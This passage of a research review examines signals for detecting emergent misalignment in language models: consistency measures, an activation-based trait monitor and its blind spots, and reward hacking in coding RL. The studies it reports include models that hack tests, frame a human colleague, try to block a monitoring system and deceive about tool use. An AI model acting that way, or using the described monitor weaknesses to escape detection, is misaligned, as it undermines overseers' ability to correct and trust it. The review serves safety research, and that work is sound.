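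For character p and question q, let μ_pq be the average rating and σ_pq the standard deviation over the ten repetitions. The two measures are:

S = the standard deviation of μ_pq across characters, averaged over questions

R = 1 / (the average of σ_pq over all characters and questions)

Moral susceptibility (S) measures how much the answers depend on the character. Moral robustness (R) measures how stable the answers are when the prompt stays the same. If the average standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.4, R falls from 10 to 2.5.

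The table shows changes relative to the original models, based on the first version of the paper. The secure-code figures for R follow from the differences the paper reports, and both DeepSeek figures for R follow from the overall average.

| Model | S, insecure code | S, secure code | R, insecure code | R, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +112% | −9% | −69% | −43% |
| GPT-4.1 | +37% | −20% | −66% | −54% |
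| Qwen3-235B | +61% | +2% | −88% | −77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +11% | +6% | about −37% | about −37% |

R fell by an average of 65% after training on insecure code, the result Costa and Vicente emphasize, but it also fell by about 53% in the controls, so most of the fall may come from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The revised paper excludes DeepSeek, which answered most open-ended questions with code, and adds Qwen3.5. In that version, R falls by 75% after insecure code and by 60% in the controls. An alarm based on a large fall in R would therefore go off in many harmless runs. S separates the two groups better, since it rose by an average of 55% after insecure code and changed little in most of the controls.

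Some of the rise in S could come from how the models use the rating scale, since the misaligned models gave extreme ratings more often. Ratings split equally between 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 2.5 for ratings split equally between 0 and 5. The same effect would lower R. Temperature also makes R harder to interpret. Costa and Vicente used 0.1, at which a 60–40 choice between two single-token answers becomes about 98–2, so a small shift in a near tie can make the answers look much more or less stable.

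Costa and Vicente suggest that the model partly loses its ability to keep characters distinct and steady. Marks and colleagues describe training as moving the Assistant towards a worse character, which wouldn't require that loss. Both could happen together. If Costa and Vicente are right, the inconsistency might reflect damage to the model rather than a new priority competing with an old one.

The researchers compared the original models with the finished fine-tuned versions and measured no fine-tuning checkpoints before onset. They list tracking S and R during fine-tuning as future work. The results don't show whether inconsistency rose before the misalignment, at the same time or afterwards, so they don't establish a lead time.

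### Why any shift makes answers less consistent

Suppose a researcher records whether a model hides a mistake, scoring 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the model hides the mistake with probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). At p = 0.02 this is 0.0196, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.25, nearly 13 times as much. Inconsistency therefore rises during any shift from rarely hiding mistakes to hiding half of them, even if the shift is slow and smooth. Inconsistency then falls as the model comes to hide most of its mistakes.

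This can look like early warning. In the hypothetical run in the opening section, onset came when the model put the new goal first in 60% of conflicts. If that share rises steadily, the variance peaks at 50%, which always comes before onset. But the variance depends entirely on the average here, so a researcher who plotted the average would have had the same information. (Critical slowing down concerns something else, the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next.)

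Splitting the variance into two parts makes it more informative. If prompt i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average over all prompts, then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right is variation within prompts, which appears when a researcher repeats the same question. The other is variation between prompts.

| Pattern | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
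|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts at 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half at 20%, half at 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three patterns have the same average and total variance, so a researcher who asked each question once would find about half the answers going each way and couldn't tell the patterns apart. The share of the variance that lies between prompts is 0, 0.36 and 1 for the three patterns, and this share doesn't automatically rise as the average approaches 50%.

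Estimating the share requires repeated samples. If every prompt is really at 50% and the researcher takes five samples of each, chance alone will make between-prompt variation appear to account for about 20% of the total variance, or 5% with 20 samples. The same effect made the random program in *Utility Engineering* favour one option in each pair by an average of 58.7% to 41.3%. To correct for this, the researcher can subtract from the between-prompt variance the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(n − 1), where p̂ᵢ is the observed share for a prompt and n is the number of samples per prompt.

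### Telling competing priorities from noise

If half the prompts are near 0% and half near 100%, the model may have two competing dispositions, each dominant in different situations. This is more likely if the split follows a relevant difference between prompts, such as when a model admits mistakes to users but hides them from an automated grader. If the answers depend on whether an option is labelled "A" or "B", the split probably reflects an answering habit rather than a conflict of values.

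Even a meaningful split in the model's answers could be a stable set of exceptions. It would be more worrying if answers to more and more prompts switched to the same side over successive checkpoints, especially if the prompts covered unrelated topics and the training data hadn't changed.

If a model's answers split nearly 50/50 on every prompt, noise or indifference is the simpler explanation. But the model might instead settle into one of two characters at the start of each conversation. A researcher could check for this by asking two questions in the same conversation. Suppose the model answers each question honestly half the time. The two answers will match, both honest or both dishonest, in 50% of conversations if they are independent, and in nearly all conversations if one underlying disposition determines both.

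Goal consolidation could make inconsistency rise or fall, depending on which checkpoints researchers compare. Suppose a new goal determines the model's choice in 10% of conflict scenarios at step 3,000, 50% at step 5,000 and 90% at step 7,000. The total variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, then returns to 0.09. Researchers who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see no change in variance, although the model's priorities had almost reversed.

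The total may not rise at all. If the old tendencies already produce the behaviour in half the scenarios and never in the others, the total starts at its maximum of 0.25. A general goal that led to the same choice in every scenario would only reduce it, and preference cycles might disappear too. On these measures, the model would seem to become more consistent, much as Mazeika and colleagues found in more capable models.

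## Internal signals of emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took measurements throughout fine-tuning, unlike Costa and Vicente, to try to detect emergent misalignment from a model's activations without questioning the model at every checkpoint. Their monitor was very accurate on new datasets, but it usually flagged misalignment when it appeared, not before.

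### How the monitor predicts misalignment

The monitor follows seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, asking for the trait and five asking for its opposite. They paired each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations in one layer just before the model would begin its answer. This gave 150 sets of activations for the trait and 150 against it. The direction for trait t is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

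d_t = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

All seven directions come from the starting model and stay fixed. Every 10 training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, such as a question about its favourite music, and averaged the activations. The drift on trait t at checkpoint k is:

Δ_t(k) = (h(k) · d_t − h(0) · d_t) / ‖h(0)‖

Here h(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k, and h(0) is the average for the starting model. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along the direction. Dividing by the length of h(0) makes drift comparable across models, since typical activations were about 80 times larger in some models than in others. If h(0) has a length of 100 and the dot product with the harmlessness direction falls from 12 to −8, the drift on harmlessness is −0.20.

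For each model, a separate regressor (a program that learns from examples to predict a number) predicts the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

To measure the actual rate, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. After discarding refusals, stray code and incoherent answers, they calculated:

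misalignment rate = answers with an alignment score below 30 / all remaining answers

A checkpoint counts as dangerous if this rate exceeds 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if it predicts a rate above 6%. Nghiem and colleagues chose this threshold using only calibration data. With 72 usable answers, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can change the label. If a model's true rate is 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

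### Accuracy on new datasets

The experiments used low-rank adapters to fine-tune four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on seven datasets. Each pairing of model and dataset had three runs with different random seeds, and each run had 13 checkpoints.

| Use | Training data |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Insecure code |
| Calibration | Mostly harmless requests, with a few harmful ones that the assistant obeys |
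| Calibration | Bad medical advice |
| Calibration | School maths problems, as a harmless control |
| Held out | Risky financial advice |
| Held out | Subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice |
| Held out | Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 |

The regressors were trained on 624 calibration checkpoints. The held-out datasets provided another 468 checkpoints, 217 dangerous and 251 safe. The table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the same kind of regressor. For most of these other inputs, it shows results from the regression method that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

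| What the regressor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 4 | 5 |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting (another method based on decision trees) | 5 | 29 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 36 | 53 |
| One direction for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| The seven main directions of activation change in the calibration runs | 39 | 5 |
| Overall distance the activations had moved | 52 | 5 |
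| Size of the adapter's weight change in each layer | 37 | 27 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

Given one dangerous and one safe checkpoint chosen at random, the random forest using the seven traits ranks the dangerous one higher 98.9% of the time. The seven traits' lead over the other inputs depends partly on the regression method. With linear regression, they did worse overall than the directions taken from the activation changes. The calibration data also did not clearly favour the random forest over gradient boosting, so the count of 5 false alarms may be slightly optimistic.

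Training loss did badly as a warning sign because it falls even when a model is learning harmless data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did find that misalignment mostly rises as the loss falls within a run.

The choice of traits seems to matter. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced them with seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. The monitor made the same decisions with only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility as it did with all seven traits. With only harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, it missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. The most useful traits also varied between models, so a large drift on honesty, for example, is poor evidence that dishonesty is driving the change.

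About 79% of the variation in the calibration runs' final drift lay along a single combination of the traits, mainly lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. Tracking only that combination would be simpler but would discard useful information. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along it, yet the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtly wrong advice.

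The false alarm figure comes from a fairly easy test. All 12 held-out runs that never became dangerous used the number sequences, which hardly changed the activations. Those runs account for 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, and the monitor raised no alarms in any of them. A better test would use harmless training that changes the model a lot.

### When the alarm came

Nghiem and colleagues calculated the lead time as the step at which the measured rate first exceeded 6%, minus the step at which the predicted rate first did. In the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, the results were:

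| Alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before onset | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After onset | 4 |

The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps; individual leads ranged from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. The researchers therefore recommend using the monitor to screen checkpoints rather than to give advance warning.

The breakdown of errors by model implies that all nine errors came from the eight mistimed alarms. The alarm came one checkpoint early in all three Llama runs on risky financial advice and two checkpoints early in one Qwen run, which accounts for the five false alarms. It came one checkpoint late in three Gemma runs and another Qwen run, which accounts for the four misses.

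Even the early alarms may not reflect a precursor. Suppose the misalignment rate rises from 2% to 5% to 9% over three checkpoints. A regressor that overestimates the rate by two points will cross a 6% threshold at the second checkpoint, one checkpoint before the real rate does. It would appear to give 10 steps of warning, although it had only overestimated the current rate.

Checkpoints 10 steps apart also can't measure a shorter lead. If the predicted rate crosses 6% at step 31 and the measured rate would have crossed at step 39, both crossings first appear at step 40. In the 16 simultaneous cases, the predicted rate could have crossed anywhere from nearly 10 steps before the measured rate to nearly 10 steps after it. Noise in the measured rate adds uncertainty, since one unlucky answer can make the recorded onset earlier.

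The regressor is trained to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect one would have zero lead in every run. More frequent checkpoints therefore wouldn't be enough to find a precursor. Researchers could instead train the regressor to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later, then check whether the seven drifts improve on a forecast from the current misalignment rate. That would test whether the activations contain any information about the future that the model's answers do not.

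### Harmless training that moves the model

Nghiem and colleagues ran a harder test for false alarms. They took 1,000 prompts per seed from a dataset about extreme sports whose original answers encourage reckless behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned every model separately on the reckless and the careful answers. Neither set was in the monitor's calibration data.

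| Model | Actual misalignment rate, reckless / careful | Predicted rate, reckless / careful |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0% | 14.7% / 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 0% | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0% | 16.3% / 0.6% |

By the final checkpoint, careful training had on average moved Llama's trait readings 72% as far as reckless training had, and Qwen's 65% as far, so an alarm based on distance alone could easily have confused the two. The seven-trait monitor mostly distinguished them. Across these 24 runs, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, so the monitor caught only half of those. When linear regression replaced the random forest, the monitor raised false alarms on all 45 safe Mistral checkpoints.

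Longer training on harmless data caused more false alarms. The researchers trained each model for 626 steps on Alpaca, the harmless instruction data that Bhatia and colleagues also used. The misalignment rate stayed below 6%, but an alarm based only on the main combination of traits fired at about 69% of checkpoints.

They fixed this with a different monitor that uses the distance along the main combination, the step number and the ratio of the two. Its calibration data include a long harmless run. On equally long runs with risky financial advice, it missed no dangerous checkpoints, and its false alarm rate on Alpaca was at most 2.8% in any model. The monitor outputs a probability that a checkpoint is dangerous and raises an alarm above 50%, but the result is sensitive to this cutoff. A cutoff of 40% would have raised alarms on a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and a cutoff of 60%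 would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones.

### When calibration stops working

The monitor is much less reliable on runs that differ from those it was trained on. This table summarizes the main tests of the random forest.

| What changed | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarm rate | After an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights instead of an adapter | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% missed, 2.6% false alarms |
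| A new model, Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% | 0% missed, 5.9% false alarms |
| A new model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% | 16.4% missed, 0% false alarms |
| Calibration without advice or extreme sports | 68.0% | 0% | 7.6% missed, 5.3% false alarms |
| A starting model that is already misaligned | 100% | 0% | No reliable setting found |

For full fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold to a predicted rate of 3.5%. They chose this value using the test results, so a developer without those results might do worse. Full fine-tuning also moved the activations much faster. The drift along the main combination had levelled off by step 10, compared with about step 60 for adapters. The first new checkpoint was at step 10, so the researchers could observe hardly any of the earlier stage.

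For each of the two larger models, the adjustment was to calibrate a new regressor on that model's own runs. Before this, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B, although its calibration data included the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and missed none in Phi-4, which comes from a different family. A developer would have had little reason to expect this, so even a related model needs its own test. A smaller change, having GPT-4.1 reword the system prompts that define the seven traits while keeping their meaning, raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed in the main test from 1.8% to 8.8%.

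The fourth test shows how much the method depends on having similar harm in the calibration data. The researchers removed all three advice datasets from calibration and tested the monitor on them. It still worked well if the calibration data included the reckless sports answers, but without them it missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The calibration data then contained 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, 3 for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. A random forest averages the rates in its calibration data, so if none of them exceeds 6%, its prediction can't either. No pattern of activations could therefore have set off the alarm for Qwen or Gemma. Mistral's monitor missed only 1.9%, even though its calibration data contained no bad advice, so the dangerous examples don't have to come from the same subject.

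This also makes the main result less surprising. Two of the three held-out datasets contain bad advice, and so does the medical dataset used for calibration. When the researchers left the medical dataset out of calibration and tested the monitors on it, Llama's monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints and the Qwen and Gemma monitors missed all of them. Nobody has dangerous examples of goal consolidation to calibrate with, so developers would have to use another kind of misalignment and hope that it looks similar inside the model.

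The last row matters because a developer may not know that a starting model is already misaligned. The monitor measures change from a starting point, so it may have failed because a model that begins misaligned can stay that way without changing much. After recalibration, the monitor flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. The best balance came near 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 10% of safe ones. However, that threshold treats a checkpoint with a 20% misalignment rate as safe.

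All of these tests use supervised fine-tuning. No one yet knows whether the same seven directions would work in reinforcement learning, where misalignment can also emerge.

### Sudden turns in the adapter's weights

Another possible sign is a sudden change in how the weights move during training, which is attractive because detecting it requires no labelled examples of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two such signs. By their account, earlier work by Turner and others linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the weights, and to a sharp turn in the direction of the adapter's weights.

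Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs used the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Others began and ended with the safe ones. Each phase lasted about 700 steps. The smallest adapter had rank 1, as in the earlier work, and a larger one had rank 32. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and counted the misaligned answers.

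To detect a turn, they compared the adapter's weights v at step t with the weights five steps earlier and five steps later:

c(t) = cos(v(t+5) − v(t), v(t−5) − v(t))

If the weights move in a straight line, the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of v(t), and c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. The value for step 200 is only available at step 205, so any warning from this measure comes five steps late.

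In the first risky phase, c jumped near step 200. The gradient norm spiked at about the same step, but the researchers considered that spike spurious. Neither coincided with a change in the misalignment rate, which rose soon after the risky training began. The turn did not recur in the later phases. Instead, c rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Larger gradient spikes appeared near steps 700 and 1,400, when the researchers switched datasets, but a developer would already know about such a switch.

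The repeated rises in c may be due to noise. If the weights wander at random, the movements before and after a step are nearly at right angles, and c is close to 0. So c can rise from −1 because steady progress has slowed and noise makes up more of the movement. Rao and colleagues ignored very small movements to reduce this problem, but that wouldn't remove it entirely.

The replication also has weaknesses. It covers one model and mainly one dataset. Rao and colleagues also compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 adapter, and the two adapters may have changed at different times. The absence of a turn in the final phase might not count against the signal, because in the first set of experiments the model stayed aligned during its second round of risky training, so there may have been nothing to detect.

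These results are compatible with those of Nghiem and colleagues, because the two groups tested different signals. Rao and colleagues looked for unusual movement in the weights, regardless of what it meant. The trait monitor measures how far the activations have moved in directions chosen for their meaning, and it learns from labelled runs which movements accompany misalignment. A simple measure of weight change also did badly in the monitoring study, where the regressor missed about half of the dangerous checkpoints when it used only the overall size of the adapter's change. Weight changes can fail as a signal even when activations reveal the model's current state well.

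### Response length and other accidents of the data

Rao and colleagues also nearly drew the wrong conclusion about how easily misalignment can be undone. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, and the model then stayed aligned when training on the risky answers resumed. A developer might have wrongly concluded that brief training on safe data gives lasting protection.

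The researchers then noticed that the safe financial answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. The experiment doesn't explain how length had this effect, but it shows that the earlier behaviour depended on more than whether the advice was safe.

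Realignment itself is probably real. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that it reduced misalignment to near zero in most of the task combinations it covered. Length matching calls into question how quickly realignment happens and how long it lasts. The form of the data can also affect how misalignment starts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the training prompts but not their content had a large effect on how well the data caused misalignment.

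The same problem could affect the extreme sports test. Nghiem and colleagues matched the prompts, but in describing the test they don't mention matching the length of the reckless and careful answers. Their monitor measures activations on unrelated prompts before the model has written anything, so answer length can't affect the reading directly, but it could still affect what the model learned in training. Repeating the test with matched lengths would settle this fairly easily.

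Harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) met a similar definition of misalignment. A dataset of scatological preferences gave 4.5%. Both figures are close to the 6% at which Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous. Training on their own dataset of careful sports answers gave rates below 1%, so harmless training does not usually reach 6%. But a monitor could predict the rate correctly and still lead developers to investigate a model that had only acquired unusual preferences.

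Damage to a model's abilities can also accompany misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that fine-tuning made every model less coherent and some less capable. In an extreme case, Nghiem and colleagues trained all of Mistral's weights on the number sequences. The model appeared to reach a misalignment rate of about 30%, but they concluded that it had broken down and excluded it from their claims.

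### What the model learns first

Changes in behaviour may provide more warning than any of these internal signals. In a workshop study also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) saved a checkpoint every two steps while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used medical and maths data, each in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for hallucination (invented facts) and "evil" (an intention to harm or manipulate people).

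In the misaligned medical runs, the hallucination score began rising at step 2 and the evil score at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the evil score had reached about 31 out of 100 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led evil by 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but the starting points they give are only 12 to 14 steps apart. They may have measured between the two scores' peaks, but a developer would care about when evil first appeared.

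The hallucination score also gave false alarms. In the maths runs, it rose above 60 while the evil score stayed near zero. Hallucination scores stayed low on clean data, so they distinguished misaligned data from clean data but didn't show whether malicious behaviour would follow.

A likely reason is that hallucination is close to what the misaligned medical data teach. A model that practises giving wrong medical answers will soon give wrong answers elsewhere, and the wider change in character comes later, if at all. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a similar order when they fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one. In those seven runs, the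 models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training once the model has nearly finished learning the task, which can work when a developer has a good measure of the intended skill. But near-complete learning would be much too common to serve as a warning sign. If the models in the other 17 runs also learned to write insecure code, an alarm based on near-complete learning would have been false in 17 of 24 runs. The gap between learning the task and changing more broadly may also be shorter than it looks, because a small rise in misalignment has to grow before it becomes statistically significant. One strongly misaligned DeepSeek run showed no significant difference at step 8 of 40 and a sharp decline afterwards, so the gap could have been a few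 steps.

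## Misalignment across checkpoints of reinforcement learning on hackable tasks

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Unlike the harmful training in the fine-tuning experiments, reward hacking can begin at a point in reinforcement learning that nobody chose. In some experiments, a model that hacks coding tests also starts to behave badly in situations unrelated to code.

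If hacking came before the wider change, it would be a convenient warning sign, because developers could monitor it with little extra work. Reinforcement learning already produces thousands of attempts, and a program can check each one for known exploits. The wider change doesn't show up in coding attempts, so developers have to run separate tests on a checkpoint to find it.

The start of hacking is also easier to date than a change in values. *SimHack* (2026) dates it to the first training step where at least half of the sampled attempts hack. Developers who don't know what the exploit looks like can compare the training reward with a cleaner reward that the model isn't trained on. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates onset to the point where both the shortcut behaviour and the gap between the two rewards pass set thresholds.

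Hacking may become visible only some time after a model first learns it. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that models could pick up hacking from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples contained it, and that the behaviour then resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Monitoring that started with reinforcement learning would miss where the problem began.

### The UK institute's reproduction

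The main public evidence comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), in which Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to reproduce a 2025 result from Anthropic. By their account, Anthropic found that models which learned to hack in its production coding environments became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Claude's weights and many of the training details aren't public.

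Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes of Olmo 3 (about 7 and 32 billion weights) and two of GPT-OSS (about 20 and 120 billion) on programming problems, in an environment with three known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the problems, so a model that passed the tests had usually done so by hacking.

The models learned about the flaws in two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the researchers first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers that described the hacks, and the prompts during reinforcement learning didn't mention them. Because of a configuration mistake, a third group of runs used both the documents and the system prompt.

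In the prompted setting they varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model, much like the one in Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs. Training then maximizes:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over text the current model writes, where π and π₀ are the text's probabilities under the current and starting models. The researchers set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and all four models learned to hack with most of these values. In the document setting, β was always 0. Both Olmo models learned to hack in that setting, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

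They began with Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations and dropped two of them from the final results.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Used in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Betley questions | Answers to open-ended questions from the emergent misalignment research | Yes |
| Alignment Questions | Answers to questions that can touch on self-preservation and autonomy | Yes |
| Monitor Disruption | Whether the model tries to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misalignment | Yes |
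| Frame Colleague | Whether the model frames a human colleague for misconduct | Yes |
| Goals | What the model says its goals are | No, because the original judge counted evasive answers as misaligned |
| Exfil Offer | How the model responds to an encoded offer | No, because most open models couldn't decode it |

Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague are much closer to real work than the question sets. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) adapted both scenarios for its own replication. In its version of Monitor Disruption, the model could blackmail someone to block the monitoring system. In its version of Frame Colleague, the model worked for a trading firm that would expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager were caught breaking the rules.

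The malign generalization score averages the misalignment rates. Two of the six evaluations were dropped, but the published figures equal the sum of the remaining four rates divided by six, as if the dropped evaluations had scored zero. Dividing by four would raise every score by half. The choice of divisor doesn't affect comparisons between the runs, but dividing by six makes the absolute numbers look lower.

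### One scenario accounts for most of the rise

These are the results for the runs with documents that Golechha and colleagues list individually.

| Setting | Model and seed | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
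| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Documents and prompt | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 44% | 2% | 10.1% |
| Documents and prompt | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 71% | 3% | 14.8% |
| Documents and prompt | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 16% | 3% | 5.6% |
| Documents and prompt | GPT-OSS 20B, seed 2 | 0% | 14% | 2.3% |

In the most misaligned run with documents alone, Frame Colleague accounted for 65 of the 77 percentage points that went into the combined score. That model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the Betley questions. A model that frames a colleague about two times out of three is alarming, but the change is too concentrated in one scenario to count as value reorganization.

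Results also varied a lot between seeds. Two Olmo 7B runs with the same documents and settings both learned to hack, but one framed the colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. A developer who saw the hacking in one run could not have predicted how often the other would frame the colleague.

Each setting had a control in which the researchers removed the flaws from the environment, so the model could earn reward only by solving the problems. In the document setting, the Olmo 7B control still drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the increase in the hacking runs less clearly significant. Olmo 32B showed a significant increase over its control. In the prompted setting, the control used a β of 0.02, but three of the four highest-scoring runs used 0, so the comparison mixes the effects of hacking and the penalty.

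One prompted result for Olmo 7B is hard to interpret. The combined score was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with a β of 0.02. Golechha and colleagues told a commenter that the model had not learned to hack without the penalty, but they wrote in a figure caption in their post that hacking rates were similar with and without it. If their reply is right, the model scored about the same whether or not it had learned to hack.

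Training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning, also significantly increased the combined misalignment score of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. Golechha and colleagues say this did not happen in Anthropic's experiments. GPT-OSS 120B then failed to learn hacking in the document setting, so an alarm based on hacking would have missed the increase. When the prompt was added, the same model did learn to hack, and it scored significantly lower than the comparison models.

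### Whether hacking came first

Golechha and colleagues evaluated misalignment at every checkpoint for only one run, an Olmo 7B model in the document setting that became one of their most misaligned. They plot its hacking and misalignment rates together but don't define an onset for either or say which rose first, so the run has no published lead time. For every other run, they picked one checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked. If hacking passed 50% at step 100 and they evaluated the model at step 200, the evaluation couldn't show whether misalignment appeared at step 50 or step 190.

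Jose and Stastny describe the timing more clearly. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, usually for 24 steps, and repeated each condition four or five times. Misalignment rose as hacking began and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This timing counts as concurrent detection in the terms used for other signals.

However, their curves are averages over several runs, which could hide a short delay between hacking and misalignment. Suppose misalignment always appears three steps after hacking, but hacking starts anywhere between step 5 and step 20. Both averages would then rise gradually over much the same period of training. Individual runs would show the delay if the researchers evaluated them often enough.

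Hacking can also stop and start again. In several of the UK team's longer runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it later relearned hacking more robustly. The researchers don't know why. An onset criterion would have to specify whether the first rise in hacking counts, since a lead time measured from the first rise could be much longer than one measured from the second.

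### Hacking without wider misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 without the documents or the hints, using a varied set of flawed coding environments. The models discovered the exploits on their own, and both came to hack frequently. They also hacked more in environments they hadn't trained on, and in one of these, hacking increased steadily over training.

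Learning to hack did not lead to wider misalignment. Misalignment scores on Anthropic's six evaluations stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training. Misalignment rates on the Betley questions were around 1%. An automated auditing tool found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions of GPT-OSS. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was evil. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, but misalignment scores barely changed.

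They think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. The trained models often tried one exploit in a new environment and gave up if it failed, even when a better one was easy to find. This looks more like the separate tendencies Ngo describes before consolidation than like a single goal.

The two models aren't immune to emergent misalignment in general, because supervised fine-tuning can cause it in them. Another possible explanation is that training on documents teaches a model to think of reward hacking as a trait of bad AI systems, so learning to hack activates the rest of that character. But Golechha and colleagues saw some misalignment in the prompted setting, so training on documents can't be necessary for misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that nearly all of their tasks involved software and that their training may have been too short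 or poorly tuned.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an earlier, intermediate result. A model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but its deception about using tools increased over reinforcement learning, while the baseline model's fell. Hacking may lead to a limited kind of dishonesty more often than to a broad change in character.

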